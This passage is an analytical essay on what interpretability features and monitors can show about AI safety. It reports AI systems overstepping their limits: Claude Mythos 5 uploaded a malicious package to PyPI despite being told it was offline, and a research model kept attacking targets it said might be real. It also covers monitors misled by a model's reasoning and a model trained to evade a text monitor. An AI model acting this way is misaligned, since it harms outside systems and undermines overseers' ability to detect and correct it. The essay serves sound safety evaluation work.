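Anthropic also used features to decide which training transcripts to examine. *Section 4b* of the same notes describes a pipeline that sampled transcripts, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking reached the 99th percentile of activation, grouped them, and filtered for concerning behaviour. A threshold set at a percentile produces about the same number of flags whether or not anything is wrong. If a feature flags 10,000 of a million transcripts and only 100 of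 the million are concerning, at most 1% of the flagged transcripts can be concerning. This is acceptable for choosing what to examine if the later steps are good at discarding false alarms. But nobody can estimate how many concerning transcripts fell below the threshold without also examining a sample of the unflagged ones.

### What Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic made fuller use of internal evidence after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious of the four incidents it assessed in September 2026, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first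 took this as evidence of what the model believed, but later said it should not have made such strong claims.

Most of the reasons for doubt came from the model's behaviour. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27%, compared with 13%).

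For the internal evidence, Anthropic used the template lens, or T-lens, and the written explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. Each word therefore has a direction, and comparing an activation with it gives a single number, much as a probe does.

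Where the model described its environment as simulated, words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. If 8.2% is the right background rate, about 70% of those raised scores would have occurred anyway, so the 11.6% figure alone would overstate the evidence of hidden doubt. The rest may reflect doubt about whether the internet was real, or about something else, such as whether the next step would work.

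The written explanations gave a more specific result. The model referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) an explanation indicated that something was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question the simulation, so the explanations weren't just repeating nearby words. But "real" is ambiguous. One explanation described a "real Stripe Checkout page" when the model was using a test card number. A model that believed it was in a simulation could still represent the page as a working checkout page rather than, say, an error message. Explanations from simulated exercises would be a good comparison. If about 19% of them also called things real, the result would be weak evidence that the model doubted it was in a simulation.

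During replays of the incident, Anthropic also asked the model whether it was doing any harm. Of 2,430 answers in which it said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) had explanations that repeatedly described rationalisation. Anthropic points out that an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and probably would have continued with the task.

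A comparison in another incident doesn't resolve this. An unreleased research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic looked for the same sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found none. If the comparison used only the other 15 of the 225 answers, there would be about a 48% chance of finding none even if the sign were equally common in both groups. Also, an answer that announces a decision to stop contains no argument for continuing. A harder test would use answers in which a model argues, correctly and for good reasons, that its target is simulated.

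Anthropic considers the internal results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It warns that written explanations can be made up, and it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. These judgements seem about right to me.

The experiments also leave open whether hidden doubt would have made any difference. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of them. Only unambiguous statements that the target was real stopped it from using its original route. Since acknowledging that the internet might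 be real had so little effect, unexpressed doubt may not have had much either. These experiments changed the text the model read, so they can't show what suppressing or strengthening the doubt itself would do.

### What each safety claim requires

These cases use units for different purposes, and the evidence that a developer needs depends on the purpose.

| Safety claim | What must be true of the unit | Evidence needed | What would undermine it |
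|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: "The unit is active, so something is probably wrong" | It is active mainly for the concept | Purity at the frequencies found in deployment | A common harmless trigger |
| All-clear: "The unit is silent, so nothing is wrong" | It responds to nearly every instance | Response rate over the whole concept, including rare, disguised and unspoken cases | One important kind of case that leaves it inactive |
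| Explanation: "The model did this because it was hiding something" | It distinguishes the concept from rival explanations, and it influenced the behaviour | Hard negatives that resemble the incident, and an intervention during a replay | The same activation in innocent episodes |
| Repair: "Suppressing the unit fixes the problem" | It controls the bad behaviour and little else | Effects on many prompts, including side effects, random controls and backup components | New problems, or the old one returning by another route |

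Anthropic's classifiers for offensive hacking show how much an alarm's usefulness depends on where it is used. Anthropic ran three of them on the transcripts of its three main incidents. All three triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was attacking practice targets as instructed. The classifiers detect hacking well, but during a hacking exercise they are poor at singling out attacks on real companies. Anthropic doesn't use them in such exercises because they flag too much. The same flags would be far more informative in an ordinary office assistant, where nobody should be hacking.

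The frequency of bad behaviour also varies between settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute hacking test. A monitor's purity will be far higher in runs like those than in a service where such behaviour is rare.

For an all-clear, purity hardly matters. Let d be the probability, before looking at the unit, that a model is being deceptive. If the unit stays silent, the probability becomes

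P(deceptive given silent) = d·(1 − r) / [d·(1 − r) + (1 − d)·(1 − f)]

where r and f are the response rate and the false alarm rate. With d at 10% and f at 1%, a response rate of 95% brings the probability down to about 0.6%. If the 95% came from crude lies and the unit catches only 20% of disguised ones, silence leaves the probability of disguised deception at about 8%, hardly lower than before.

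Repeating the test helps only if the unit's misses are independent. A unit that randomly fails to activate on 80% of deceptive answers will almost certainly activate on at least one of 100. But if the model deceives in a way that never activates the unit, repeating the test 100 times adds no evidence. Feature absorption could cause this for an entire category of deception, such as phishing.

The situations in which the unit stayed inactive must also resemble those in which the developer will rely on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its agents, but that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during later, monitored use. Long jobs on networked computers were hard to reproduce in 24 hours, so a unit's inactivity during the review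 would have provided little evidence about those jobs.

Explaining a model's behavior by a unit requires evidence of both what activates the unit and how it affects the behavior. Suppose a "concealment" feature is active when a model deletes files. Hard negatives can show that the feature doesn't respond to ordinary clean-up, but the model might have deleted the files even without it. Replaying the episode with the feature suppressed would test this, although another component might compensate. If the model no longer deletes the files but otherwise completes its task normally, concealment becomes a much better explanation.

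A repair has to meet the strictest conditions on how the unit affects outputs, because it will affect every user. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, suppressing features connected with noticing tests was useful for investigating the model even though it sometimes increased misbehaviour, but it would have been a poor permanent change. A repair can tolerate a unit that also activates on some unrelated inputs. For example, if a feature for malicious code is also active on harmless scripts, suppressing it there does little harm as long as nothing users care about changes.

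### Leads and safety arguments

None of the published findings above fully meets the standard for its row of the table, but they can still be useful as leads. A lead only needs to be more promising than the alternatives an investigator could examine. If a feature flags 100 transcripts and only five contain a real problem, reading those 100 may still be far quicker than searching a million at random. The investigator can then confirm each problem from what the model did, so the conclusion doesn't have to depend on the feature's label.

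Internal evidence is also valuable because it can fail in different ways from the model's own account. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic ran a monitor that reads a transcript, including the model's reasoning, and flags dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This monitor was a language model, not a probe, but the result shows why even noisy evidence is worth having if it doesn't rely on the model's account.

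There is some evidence that such leads improve investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave written explanations of activations to automated agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the explanations and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. But because the model really was misaligned, we can't infer from their success how often they would find a convincing problem in a model that had none.

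A safety argument needs more than leads, because it has to support a conclusion about problems that nobody has found. Anthropic's reports give internal evidence a modest role in such arguments. One of its risk reports includes "exploratory" interpretability work among the evidence that its models couldn't undermine the tests of their alignment, alongside the models' limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of their ability to carry out sabotage. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes. This would be a much smaller worry if a unit could reliably reveal such awareness.

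Several weak findings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If two independent findings are each three times as likely when a model is deceptive as when it is not, together they should multiply the odds of deception by nine. But if both findings come from tools that read the same activations and respond to the same misleading phrase, the second adds little, and the odds only about triple. The T-lens results and the written explanations in the Mythos 5 incident both came from the model's activations, so their agreement is better evidence that the activations contained a certain concept than that the model believed it was on the real internet. The replays with edited transcripts are more independent because they measure the model's behavior.

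A unit may also become less reliable once a developer relies on it as safety evidence, especially if the developer uses it in training. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows this danger, although its monitor read text rather than unit activations. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. Similarly, training a model to keep a "deception" unit inactive could remove deception or just stop the unit from detecting it. The unit would be inactive in both cases, so the developer would need tests that played no part in the training to tell them apart.

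Outsiders usually can't run such tests on a company's private model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer in that position can judge whether a conclusion follows from a stated result, but can't check whether a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" is also active on ordinary clean-up scripts. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access for its investigation of the hacking incidents, and has published the Mythos 5 transcript. If it also published the activations behind its claims and those from similar but harmless transcripts, other researchers could estimate the false alarm rates.
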